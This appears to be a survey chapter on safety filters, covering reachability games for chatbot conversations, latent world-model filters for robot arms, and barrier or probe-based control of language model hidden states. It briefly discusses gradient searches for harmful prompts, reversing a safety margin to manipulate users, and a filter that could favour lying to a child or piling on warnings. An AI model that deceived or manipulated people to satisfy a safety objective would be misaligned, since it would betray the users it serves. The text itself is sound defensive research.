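This restriction is severe for safety. Suppose a tester sorts replies into two bins, harmful and harmless. With p = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 72 samples. If all 72 replies are harmless, the tester can say with 95% confidence that harmful replies make up less than 5% of what these inputs produce. Lowering p to one in a million would take about 3.7 million samples, and the result would still cover only typical inputs, which an attacker doesn't use. Falcon's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁸ different prompts of ten tokens,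 and the searches by Bhargava and colleagues followed gradients to find ones that work. If just one prompt in 10⁴⁸ produced a harmful reply, random sampling would almost certainly miss it, and the method would correctly, under its own definition, leave the reply out of the reachable set.

Estimating forward reachability by random sampling therefore understates the user's options, and even a perfect estimate would be reassuring or worrying depending on who the user is. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) draws this lesson from a result by Soatto and colleagues, which suggests both attacks and defences. If prompts can move a model to any meaning, a designer can use them to steer it away from harmful meanings, but an attacker can also use them to produce those meanings.

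The designer wants a model that responds fully to the designer's inputs but cannot be steered into harm by the user's. The dynamics alone do not provide this separation. Krishnamurthy remarks that once generation starts, the prompt is the first part of the token sequence and has no special status. The designer's instructions and the user's messages share a cache and an attention mechanism, so any difference in how the model treats them has to come from training. Token choice and changes to hidden states differ from the prompt because the user has no direct access to either.

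Soatto and colleagues already sketched how a designer might use such an advantage. They gave the bot a second input v, controlled by the designer, alongside the user's input u. The user tries to reach a toxic state in as few turns as possible, while the designer tries to delay this as long as possible and interfere as little as possible with harmless conversations. They warned that checking finished sentences with a classifier may be "too little too late". Instead, they proposed simulating the conversation forward from its current state to estimate the probability that it ends in a toxic state, and intervening well before it reaches the boundary. They also argued that a bot's training data needs to include toxic text, since otherwise the bot recognises the boundary less reliably and an attacker needs fewer turns to cross it.

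They did not solve the resulting optimisation problem, and expected no tractable solution for real chatbots without strong simplifications such as linear dynamics. But the problem has the max-min form of the Isaacs equation. The designer therefore has to determine whether some prompt can produce a harmful reply, and also find a response to every message the user might send while a harmless continuation still exists.

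## Can a conversation between a person and an AI be analysed as a safety game?

A child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to pour kernels into a bowl, cover it with a plate and microwave it for four minutes. The child has taken a metal bowl, which can spark in a microwave and start a fire. Every message is friendly, and a filter for harmful text would let them all through.

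Bajcsy and Fisac built their 2024 proposal around this example. They want the chatbot to foresee what could happen after it says "take a bowl" and to say "take a microwave-safe bowl" instead. Soatto and colleagues had imagined a user who tries to make a chatbot toxic. The child in this example means no harm, but the analysis still treats the child's next moves as an opponent's, because the chatbot doesn't know what the child will do.

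### Values and needs

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish a person's *values* from their *needs*. The AI should promote values as far as it can, and they go into the objective it maximises. Needs are hard constraints, and safety means the person's critical needs are met at all times. An AI that only maximised a total score could accept a small risk of fire in return for enough good popcorn, but a hard constraint rules out that trade.

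Hard constraints are difficult to apply when two needs conflict. Bajcsy and Fisac count physical injury, financial ruin, social ostracism and psychological harm as possible failures. Suppose a patient asks about a serious diagnosis, and the truth would cause psychological harm while silence would delay treatment. If both outcomes count as failures, no safe reply exists. The AI can still choose the reply with the larger margin, but only if somebody has put distress and illness on one numerical scale, which is the kind of trade-off the constraints were supposed to avoid.

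### The state of the game

The full state has three parts: the world (the bowl, the microwave), the person's internal state (beliefs and intentions) and the AI's internal state, z. Nobody can observe all three. The AI has access only to z, so Bajcsy and Fisac carry out the whole analysis there. Its dynamics are

zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, uₜ, dₜ, oₜ)

where u is the AI's output and d is the person's action, which may be a message, a thumbs-down or a purchase. The last input, o, is anything else the AI observes, such as a web page or a camera image.

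For a chatbot, z could be an embedding of the conversation so far. Bajcsy and Fisac interpret it as an *information state*, which implicitly describes all the worlds and states of mind that are possible given the information the AI has. Once the child has fetched a bowl, z should allow for the bowl being glass, china or metal. This is a strong assumption about a neural network, because training a model to predict the next token does not guarantee that its hidden vectors represent every possibility that matters.

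The failure set F also consists of internal states, namely those in which the AI assesses that a critical need may have been violated. With a margin function g(z), the maximal safe set and the safety value function are

Ω = { z₀ : some AI policy keeps zₜ outside F for all t ≥ 0, whatever the person does within the allowed limits }

V(z₀) = max over AI policies of [ min over allowed human policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of g(zₜ) ] ]

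This is the car's safety value function with the person in the place of the disturbance, and a state belongs to Ω if V is zero or more. As before, an equation for a single step replaces the search over whole policies:

V(z) = max over u of [ min over d in D(z) of min{ g(z), average over o of V(f(z, u, d, o)) } ]

D(z) is the set of actions that the analysis allows the person to take. The AI speaks first and the person responds to what it said, so the order of "max" and "min" suits a conversation.

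Averaging over o does not fit the definition of Ω. Suppose that after some reply the AI will learn which bowls are in the cupboard, which will put it in a state with value +1 with probability 95% and in a state with value −1 with probability 5%. The average is +0.9, so a filter that relied on this equation would approve the reply, even though the AI cannot rule out failure from the second state. Taking the worst case over o, as the robust version for the car did over everything unknown, would repair the equation and make the AI more cautious.

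### What may the person do?

The result of the analysis depends heavily on D(z), as the popcorn example shows. A designer can let D(z) include every possible human action or only sensible ones. Bajcsy and Fisac regard this choice as part of the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions under which engineers promise that it will work.

| Reply | The child does the likeliest thing | The child follows the reply in any way it permits | The child may do anything |
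|---|---|---|---|
| "Take a bowl" | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "Take a microwave-safe bowl, not a metal one" | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| "Wait until your parents are home" | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

In the middle column, the game gives the answer that Bajcsy and Fisac want, provided that the child can tell which bowls are microwave-safe. In the right-hand column, the chatbot loses no matter what it says, because the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave anyway. The car's filter could apply the brakes, but the chatbot can act only through what it says. If the person may do anything and can cause the failure without help, the safe set is empty and even a refusal doesn't count as safe.

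The same set determines when a filter intervenes. If the child may switch on the microwave at any moment, "take a bowl" is already too dangerous. If the child always waits for the next instruction, the chatbot can send that message and ask about the bowl just before it gives the cooking time, so a least-restrictive filter would wait until then to intervene.

Bajcsy and Fisac write that an AI should keep people safe under "any conceivable human behavior", but their formal theory allows narrower limits. For example, a designer may exclude harmful actions that a person takes while aware of the consequences. The chatbot can then avoid losing the game by warning the child, because a child who knows the danger no longer has the metal bowl in D(z). Warnings also become the easiest way to win, so a chatbot that attached a dozen of them to every recipe would do well. A designer who excluded all knowing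 harm would also leave people unprotected in some of the most serious cases. Bajcsy and Fisac's own examples of harm include a chatbot whose messages fuelled a person's thoughts of self-harm, and people who harm themselves often know what the result will be.

So the limits have to depend on the context, and traditional control engineering has no good way to set them. Hsu and colleagues report that robots which adapt their assumptions to observed human behaviour usually can no longer guarantee safety for all time, unless the designer makes further assumptions about people. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that generative AI can fill this gap, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people do and could generate many possible responses to a message, including hostile ones. They also expect the assurances to become stronger as the models improve.

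Later evidence only weakly supports that expectation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks with an AI service agent, then put 31 language-model simulators in the same role. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more accurately.

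These simulators were playing ordinary customers, and a model asked to play difficult ones may produce a wider range of behaviour. But a safety analysis needs coverage above all, and *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulators missed some of the things real users do in coding and writing tasks, and invented others. The missing behaviours are the more serious problem because the safety guarantee doesn't cover them, whereas invented ones only make a filter more cautious than necessary. Combining simulators with different gaps helped somewhat, and a designer can use this by taking the union of their predictions.

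### Who decides what counts as failure?

The failure set also needs a source. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources, distinguished by whether a need is shared or personal and whether anyone has stated it.

| Source | Whose need | How the AI learns of it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory rules | Everyone's | Designers write it down | No help with illegal or dangerous acts |
| Common sense | Everyone's | The model already has the knowledge | People need not to be electrocuted |
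| Direct feedback | One person's | The person says so | A severe food allergy |
| Need reading | One person's | The AI infers it from behaviour | A topic that recalls an undisclosed trauma |

Factory rules are the closest to what control engineers are used to, because designers can write and check them before anyone uses the system. The popcorn example relies on common sense because these rules cannot cover every bowl.

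To show that a model might supply a margin function, Bajcsy and Fisac questioned GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It identified a picture of a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard. When they gave it the popcorn conversation and asked whether the user could have come to harm, it mentioned the material of the bowl, steam trapped under the plate and the long cooking time. They call this evidence anecdotal. The question was also easy to answer with yes, since some harm is possible after almost any conversation about cooking. A margin function has the much harder task of ranking thousands of situations by how close they are to harm, giving low scores to the dangerous ones but not to the rest.

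Personal needs are harder still. Feedback through corrections or labels comes after the AI has produced its output, which may be too late to prevent a first allergic reaction. Need reading avoids this delay, but it requires the AI to watch its user closely and draw conclusions about things the user has chosen not to mention.

### The filter theorem

An AI that always played the safety game would be useless, because its only aim would be to avoid failure. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore add a safety filter to an ordinary chatbot. The filter relies on a fallback policy. If the user is a child, for example, the fallback might be to stop giving instructions and tell the child to fetch an adult. For each message the chatbot proposes, the monitor computes a number Δ(z, u), which is zero or more if the fallback could still keep the conversation safe after that message. The filter lets such messages through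 and replaces the rest with ones that pass.

Their central theorem says that if the monitor approves the fallback at the start, then z never enters F, whatever the chatbot proposes and whatever the person does within D(z). The proof is short:

1. At the start at least one message passes the check, namely the fallback's own.
2. The filter therefore sends a message that passes.
3. Since the monitor is accurate, z is not in F now, and the fallback will work from the next state whichever allowed action the person takes.
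4. In that next state the fallback's message passes the check again, and the argument repeats.

Step 4 needs a monitor that never raises a false alarm. The theorem here is modelled on one for robots by Hsu and colleagues, who say that theirs follows directly from two definitions. But they require only that the monitor never approve a dangerous action. Such a monitor could approve the start and then reject everything one step later, including the fallback, and their definition of a filter doesn't limit what the filter may do in that case. Their theorem as stated therefore has a small gap. A filter closes this gap if it uses the fallback whenever the monitor rejects everything, as their simple switching filters already do.

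As with a robot's filter, the designer doesn't need to know anything about the chatbot, and a mediocre fallback is enough. But an accurate monitor has to determine whether the fallback would keep a conversation safe forever against every allowed person, which is the original problem. The theorem shows how useful such a monitor would be, but it doesn't make one easier to build.

### Safe on paper

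A more serious weakness in the conclusion is that the theorem only keeps z out of the *inferred* failure set F. The *actual* failure set, which Bajcsy and Fisac call the privileged one, contains the real situations in which a person's critical need is violated. Some systems can observe such a failure directly, as when a driver-assistance system detects a collision, but the chatbot has no sensor in the kitchen. If the chatbot never infers that the bowl could be metal, z stays outside F and the filter meets its guarantee even while the kitchen burns.

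Hsu and colleagues prove a stronger conclusion for robots, about the real state. They define the inferred failure set as every information state that is *compatible* with a failure, and assume that the real state is always among the possibilities the robot considers. In one of their examples, a robot in an unmapped building treats all unseen space as possibly occupied and moves slowly enough to stop within the space it has already seen to be free.

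The chatbot would get the same protection if it treated every bowl as possibly metal until it learned otherwise. For this to work, the possibilities that z describes must include the real world and the real state of mind throughout the conversation, and F must contain every z for which at least one of those possibilities is a failure. A robot's sensors can mark a region of floor as free, but no sensor can mark a kitchen as free of everything that could go wrong. A chatbot that considered every allergy, faulty plug and cracked plate would be back in the right-hand column of the table.

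If the conditions fail, the game can reward the AI for not finding out about a danger. Suppose the AI counts a fire as a failure only after hearing about it. Asking "Is anything burning?" can then only lower the worst-case margin, because "yes" is an allowed answer. Maximising V therefore gives the AI no reason to ask, even though asking might save the house.

In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues show how far missing knowledge about the user can distort a safety judgement. They collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another language model rate its safety on a seven-point scale, with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, the same advice scored 5 ("safe") without the profile and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. For users with few vulnerabilities, the profile made no difference or raised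 the score. In a second experiment, the users' questions included up to five facts about themselves, but this did not fully close the gap. Nobody had validated the AI judge's ratings against human experts, so the experiment compares two inferred failure sets, one better informed than the other, and how closely either matches actual harm is unknown.

Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge the difference between the two sets. They argue that a practical system must enforce safety from the AI's point of view, because a chatbot often cannot tell whether it has hurt someone. They are right, so a "guarantee" covers less here than it did for the car.

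### What learned parts can promise

Bajcsy and Fisac propose training a filter by self-play, with one network learning the AI's safest policy while another plays the person and learns to defeat it, but they did not train one. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a similar contest between an attacker and a defender, but it covers only one prompt and one reply, so it leaves out the long-term consequences that the proposal is about. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained filters for AI agents with a value function of this kind, but they dropped the adversarial person and defined failure by outcomes in the world.

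Any such filter would be approximate, and Bajcsy and Fisac concede that this will probably limit designers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Unlike a robust guarantee, a statistical bound allows for a catastrophe even when every assumption holds, and they warn that very rare events with dramatic consequences could still occur. Chatbots hold many millions of conversations, so rare events happen regularly. A failure rate of one in a million would mean about a hundred failures in every hundred million conversations.

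### Manipulation

The proposal requires an AI that plans many turns ahead and predicts how its words will change what a person does. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that malicious or reckless developers could use the same methods against users. Reversing the sign of the margin, a small change, would make the AI look for a way to bring a person into a chosen state no matter how the person resisted.

They remain cautiously optimistic because their filter only needs predictions of which reactions are possible. A manipulator would want to know which are likely, so these predictions are harder to abuse. They also want standards and regulation to back a filter that unauthorised people cannot remove or alter. These protections would stop an intruder, but not a company that decided to manipulate its own customers.

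An AI can also manipulate a person without bad intentions. The person's beliefs are part of the state, and the AI is free to change them if that prevents a failure. Telling the child "The microwave is broken" would keep the child away from it more reliably than any advice about bowls, and the value function doesn't penalize the lie unless the designer has made honesty one of the child's needs.

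## How do safe sets work when a robot's state is learned?

Bajcsy and Fisac did not train a filter for their chatbot, but in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained one for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. If the arm grips the bag by its closed end and pulls it up sharply, the sweets will fall out whatever the arm does next, even though none of them has left the bag yet. The arm is then in the same situation as the car at 35 metres, but nobody can write down the dynamics of a soft bag of sweets or a margin function for spilling them, so Nakamura and colleagues learned both from camera images.

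### World models

A *world model* is a generative model that predicts what a robot will observe next if it takes a given action. It learns from recordings of what the robot saw and did. An encoder compresses each observation o into a latent state z, and a transition model predicts the next latent state from the present one and the control input u:

zₜ = encoder(ẑₜ, oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = transition(zₜ, uₜ)

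The hat marks a prediction made before the next observation arrives. The encoder receives this prediction along with the new image, so z can contain information that a single image doesn't show, such as how fast the bag is moving. The transition model can also run step after step without new images to simulate a future for any sequence of actions, which researchers call *imagination*.

The transition model replaces the function f in the safety Bellman equation. A hazard then needs no equation, as long as people can recognise it in a picture and the recordings contain some examples.

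### Building a latent safety filter

For the Skittles bag, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 short runs and trained a world model on them. The arm moved randomly in 1,000 runs, picked up the bag safely in 150, and spilled it in the other 150. The model's latent state has 384 numbers for each of 256 image patches, or 98,304 in total, far more than the six or so that a grid can handle.

They then marked by hand the images in which sweets had visibly spilled, and trained a small network ℓ to recognise them from the latent state z. Training pushes ℓ(z) up to at least δ for safe images and down to at most −δ for failures, where δ is a positive constant. This score replaces the margin function, but it does not measure distance from failure. A bag about to spill and a bag lying flat on the table both count as safe, so training only requires each to score at least δ.

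The value function has to account for future failures. Nakamura and colleagues learned it by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so this step requires no more spills by the real robot. They used the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, with ℓ(z) as the margin. Each simulated run starts from a real recorded observation. In the simplest experiment, the runs stop after 25 steps because longer predictions drift away from the recorded data. If the transition model is random, the equation averages over its predictions, which can hide a small chance of failure, as in Bajcsy and Fisac's equation. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several samples as a more cautious alternative.

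The same training also produces the fallback policy. The filter works like the car's, except that it checks V at the latent state the world model predicts for the proposed action. In theory the threshold is zero, but the researchers set it to 0.3 for the Skittles to allow for errors.

### Cars, blocks and Skittles

In the first test, a simulated car with constant speed had to steer around a round obstacle. A grid solver computed the exact safe set, which served as the correct answer. The latent filter, which received only images and the car's heading, classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a learned filter with access to the true position and dynamics. Of 250 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, the latent filter's fallback avoided the crash in 240, and the other filter's did so in 246.

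The second test was a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against collisions would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier ℓ reacted only at step 28, when they were lying on the table. The researchers compared the filter with SQRL, an earlier method that estimates the risk of a violation and intervenes when the estimate exceeds a chosen level.

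| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers only 50 runs, so the drop from 36% to 20% means 10 failures instead of 18, which could partly be luck. SQRL's sensitivity to its risk limit is much clearer.

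On the real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a bad controller to imitate people who lifted the bag by the closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. Without the filter, this controller spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in four, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. A well-trained controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. The same filter overrode a human operator who pulled the bag up sharply, but let the operator lift it by the open end.

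The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and have different contents. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder, which another group had trained on a huge collection of images, recognised the new bags as similar to the Skittles bag, but that the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

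*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to obstacle avoidance on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. None of these filters has a proof of safety. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes them as indispensable in practice even without strict guarantees.

### When the world model is confidently wrong

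A filter of this kind can only prevent failures that its world model predicts. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on data in which no car entered a forbidden rectangle. When they simulated a drive into it, the model produced an image of the car outside the rectangle. A value function trained on such predictions learns to rate driving into the rectangle as safe.

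Their repair treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Alongside the world model they train five or ten networks to predict the next latent state, each as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. They then measure how far the networks disagree:

q = H(mixture of all predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same coin toss, the two terms are equal and q is zero. If each confidently predicts something different, q is large. The measure therefore responds to missing knowledge and not to randomness that more data would not remove. The new margin function is

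min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − q) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε the largest acceptable disagreement. The rest of the reachability analysis stays the same, so the fallback now also steers away from states that lead into unfamiliar territory.

Seo and colleagues set ε using *conformal prediction*, a method for choosing a threshold from held-out data. For one task, they computed a high-disagreement score for each of 100 recordings not used in training and set ε to the 96th smallest. At least 95% of new recordings from the same source will then score no higher. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many truly unfamiliar situations the filter will catch, which is what matters for safety. They acknowledge that they have no assurance for the filter as a whole.

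In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tried two controllers, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitation.

| Controller | Filter | Success | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | Latent | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | Latent with uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
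| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| | Latent | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| | Latent with uncertainty | 57% | 15% | 28% |

With the imitation controller, the original latent filter did more harm than no filter. A fallback policy learned from wrong predictions can push a robot into a failure that its controller would have avoided. Accounting for uncertainty fixed this, but the arm then failed to finish in more than a quarter of the runs.

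The improvement was largest on a real Jenga tower. The researchers replayed 50 recorded movements that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the original filter and in 8% with the new one. More training data can have a similar effect. In the car task, the original filter misjudged many unsafe states when trained on only 50 random drives, but with 1,000 drives the two filters were equally accurate.

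Disagreement between networks is still an indirect sign of error, because networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, drove a simulated car through a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions continued to agree until the car crashed. As with the wet road, the state didn't include how slippery the surface was, and the car's position and heading looked familiar.

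Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the latent state that the encoder computes one step later from the real image. Recent errors determine a radius r, and the filter uses the lowest value within that distance of the next prediction:

V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ r

In effect, they estimate the bound on the disturbance while the robot is moving. They tested the method in 480 runs on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With outdated camera images, their method rescued twice as many of the failing runs as the best competing method. In simulation with a mismatched world model, the filter by Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but it often stalled.

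The method reacts only after an error has occurred, so it can't prevent a failure caused by the first unexpected error. Its theorem also gives only a weak guarantee at the settings used for the real arm. With a probability of at least 75%, the error exceeds the radius in at most about 45% of time steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer.

Even a perfect value function cannot recover information that the encoder discarded. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent state, a filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how often this happens by sorting recorded steps into cells with similar latent states and actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 30 of 100 safe steps are in such cells, a filter that makes one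 decision per cell must block at least those 30 to block every unsafe step in the data.

They compared three ways to use safety labels in a visual navigation task: training a classifier added to a finished world model, including the labels in the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder only on the labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions when all three filters were set to the same limit on missed hazards. A representation that is good for predicting the future is therefore not necessarily good for judging safety, so the hidden states of an existing model may not be suitable for a safety filter.

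### Safety rules in words

Each of these filters avoids one failure set, so a new rule normally requires training a new value function. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a single filter that takes the rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained robot model encodes the sentence, the camera images and the arm's position together, so the same scene can have different safety values under different rules.

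The results so far are modest. In a task where the robot moved a block past obstacles, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%. The filtered robot therefore cleaned only slightly more than a stationary robot, which would have had no collisions. Poor vision is only part of the problem, since a version that received the exact object positions still collided in 46% of runs in the block task and 48% in the wiping task.

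The filter responded to the wording of the rule. In the block-moving task, when the controller steered towards an object, the arm touched that object in 26% of runs if the rule named it and in 74% if the rule did not. The difference was smaller for objects new to the filter, at 52% and 60%.

The rule was stated in words, but the failure labels came from distances in the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether AI models could provide these labels by looking at images. They showed eleven vision-language models 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 76% of the images correctly but detected only 56% of the violations. Two models detected none, and the model that detected the most, 86%, also wrongly flagged 64% of the harmless images. Bajcsy and Fisac had hoped that a model's common sense could supply the failure set. Tabbara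 and colleagues' results are less encouraging, and they are much better evidence than the few questions Bajcsy and Fisac put to GPT-4.

### Barriers inside a planner

Latent spaces can also help a robot plan a whole movement in advance. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) compress an arm's seven joint angles and its hand's position into seven latent numbers. The planner changes these numbers step by step to move the hand toward its target, and converts each step back into an arm position.

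An earlier version of this planner avoided obstacles with a classifier that estimated the probability of a collision. Ravula and Ramesh give two reasons for replacing it with a signed barrier function B. A probability is almost flat far from an obstacle and changes abruptly at its edge, so it gives the planner no useful direction until it is too late. A classifier also judges each position separately and doesn't limit how quickly the next step may use up the remaining margin. The barrier function has no upper or lower limit, and each step must satisfy

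B(zₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) B(zₖ)

With α = 0.2, a step may use up at most a fifth of the margin. If a proposed step z would use more, the planner moves it in the direction in which B rises fastest:

z + κ∇B(z), with κ = (required value − B(z)) / ‖∇B(z)‖²

This restores the condition only approximately unless B is linear, and the approximation gets worse as the steps get larger.

With one fixed obstacle, the barrier planner succeeded in 75.6% of tests, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 classifier settings. The barrier was also trained on the planner's own steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the signed output. The barrier planner's success rate rose to 83.8% with four possible obstacle positions but fell to 33.0% with random obstacles. The old classifier planner succeeded in 70.5% of runs in its own test with random obstacles.

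Ravula and Ramesh explain that the barrier was trained on steps from a planner that ignored obstacles, and that in use it often encountered states that were already unsafe. Barrier functions keep a system inside a safe set but are poorly suited to returning it there, because the barrier condition requires little improvement from an unsafe state. At α = 0.05, the best setting in this test, a barrier value of −0.28 only has to rise to about −0.27.

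*Diffusion planners* start with random noise and remove it in many small steps until a usable path remains. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats these steps as the time of a dynamical system and imposes a barrier condition on each one. A quadratic program finds the smallest change to each step that satisfies the condition. Since the initial noise usually violates the constraint, the condition has to bring the path into the safe set before the last step. In a maze, the finished paths met the constraints to within a millionth, unlike ordinary diffusion paths, but the average task score fell from 1.02 to about 0.8.

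This problem is easier than the Skittles bag because the constraint is a known, differentiable formula. The program may also move every point of the path in any direction, so the controller can always make the correction it needs. The guarantee covers only the planned path, which a real robot may be unable to follow. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) address this in *D-SafeMPC* with a model predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead and corrects the path at every denoising step. They tested the method on a physical arm.

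### What robots have that text lacks

In the robot experiments, researchers can measure the outcome by checking whether the Skittles stayed in the bag or spilled onto the table. They can then put the bag back, repeat the same movement with and without the filter, and compare the results. Harm from a text may occur days later and somewhere else, so the labels usually record a judgement of the text instead of its effect. Such judgements can be wrong, as the vision-language models missed many violations even when the evidence was in the picture.

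Robots also have a model trained to predict the effects of actions. Most of the Skittles recordings were of random movements, which show what happens when the arm does something unusual. A language model's training text contains many conversations, but it seldom records what people did afterward, and almost never what the same person would have done after a different reply. BRT-Align, which applies latent reachability to generated text, can learn where a text is heading, but its state doesn't include what a reader will do with the text.

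## How is a safe region defined inside a language model's hidden states?

The filter for the Skittles bag began with a small network that learned from labelled images which latent states count as spills. Researchers can train the same kind of network on a language model's hidden states, using harmful and harmless texts as examples. The trained network computes a function b(h) that is positive for hidden states typical of harmless text and negative for those typical of harmful text. The surface where b is zero divides the space of hidden states in two.

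Most papers call the positive side a "safe set". In the car example, that term meant the states from which braking can still prevent a crash. A classifier's boundary only separates the states it accepts from those it rejects, so *safe region* is a better name. What we can infer about the future from such a region depends on how the researchers labelled the examples.

### Filtering the next token

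An early barrier method for language models did not use hidden states at all. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, compare undesirable text to an obstacle on the road. Their state x is the text so far, and a separate language model, RoBERTa, scores it. In their experiment the aim was positive text, and the score was

b(x) = P(positive) − max( P(neutral), P(negative) )

A token t passes the filter if it meets the barrier condition that Ravula and Ramesh used in their robot planner:

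b(x with t added) ≥ (1 − α) b(x)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the filter blocks only tokens that would make the score negative, and at α = 0 it blocks every token that lowers the score. Blocked tokens get probability zero. In the paper's illustration, a text starts to deny that someone will be a good researcher, and the filter turns the ending into a compliment: the person already is one.

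This filter predicts the next state exactly, because each step only adds a token to the text. A guarantee still requires at least one permitted token at every step. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, the filter is unlikely to find none, but it may have to pick one to which the model assigned a very low probability. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, stress that any suitable evaluation model can serve as the barrier without retraining the language model. However, the evaluation model has to run for every candidate token. A classifier that reads hidden states avoids most of this extra computation, because the language model has already produced those states.

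### Linear limits, learned values and polytopes

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, moved the limit inside the model. They treat the layers as time steps, so that a token's hidden state x travels through the network from one layer to the next. For each layer they train a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a weighted sum w·x and turns it into a probability, for example the probability that the text is toxic. If this exceeds a chosen limit p, LiSeCo adds the correction

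θ = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − w·x) / ‖w‖² · w

which is the shortest vector that brings the state back to the limit. Otherwise it adds nothing.

Cheng and Amo Alonso reserve "control" for methods that enforce a limit like this, and use "steering" for those that only push in a helpful direction. Their original optimisation problem also included the effect of each layer on the next. Solving it would have meant working back from the last layer for every token, so they dropped that effect and corrected each layer separately. The limit still holds at every corrected layer, but it applies to hidden states, not to text.

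In LiSeCo's experiments, the probes' scores moved into the chosen range on all three models, but even extreme settings did not eliminate toxic or negative text. In another task, LiSeCo had to make models continue English text in Spanish. Google's Gemma-2-2b did so reliably on familiar kinds of text, where the average probability that the output was Spanish was 91%, but on computer code it was only 29%. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. The probe had been trained only to tell Spanish from English, so French may well lie on the Spanish side of its boundary.

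According to *Pref-CTRL* (2026), a later extension, RE-Control (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds corrections to the hidden state and to the token scores. It finds them by gradient ascent on a value function, a three-layer network that estimates the expected reward. Unlike LiSeCo, RE-Control looks ahead, but it has no boundary between safe and unsafe states because no level of the value marks a state as unacceptable. As with the total score in the popcorn example, a large enough benefit can outweigh a small risk of harm in the expected reward.

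Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, returned to boundaries with SaP, short for Safety Polytope. A polytope is a region enclosed by flat faces. In the notation of a follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), the region consists of all z that satisfy

φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K

where z is a vector of features computed from the hidden state. SaP's features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero for any given text, and this lets individual faces specialise. One face responded most strongly to bullying and another to kidnapping, although the labels only distinguished safe from unsafe. When a hidden state falls outside the polytope, SaP uses gradient descent to look for the nearest state inside and continues from there.

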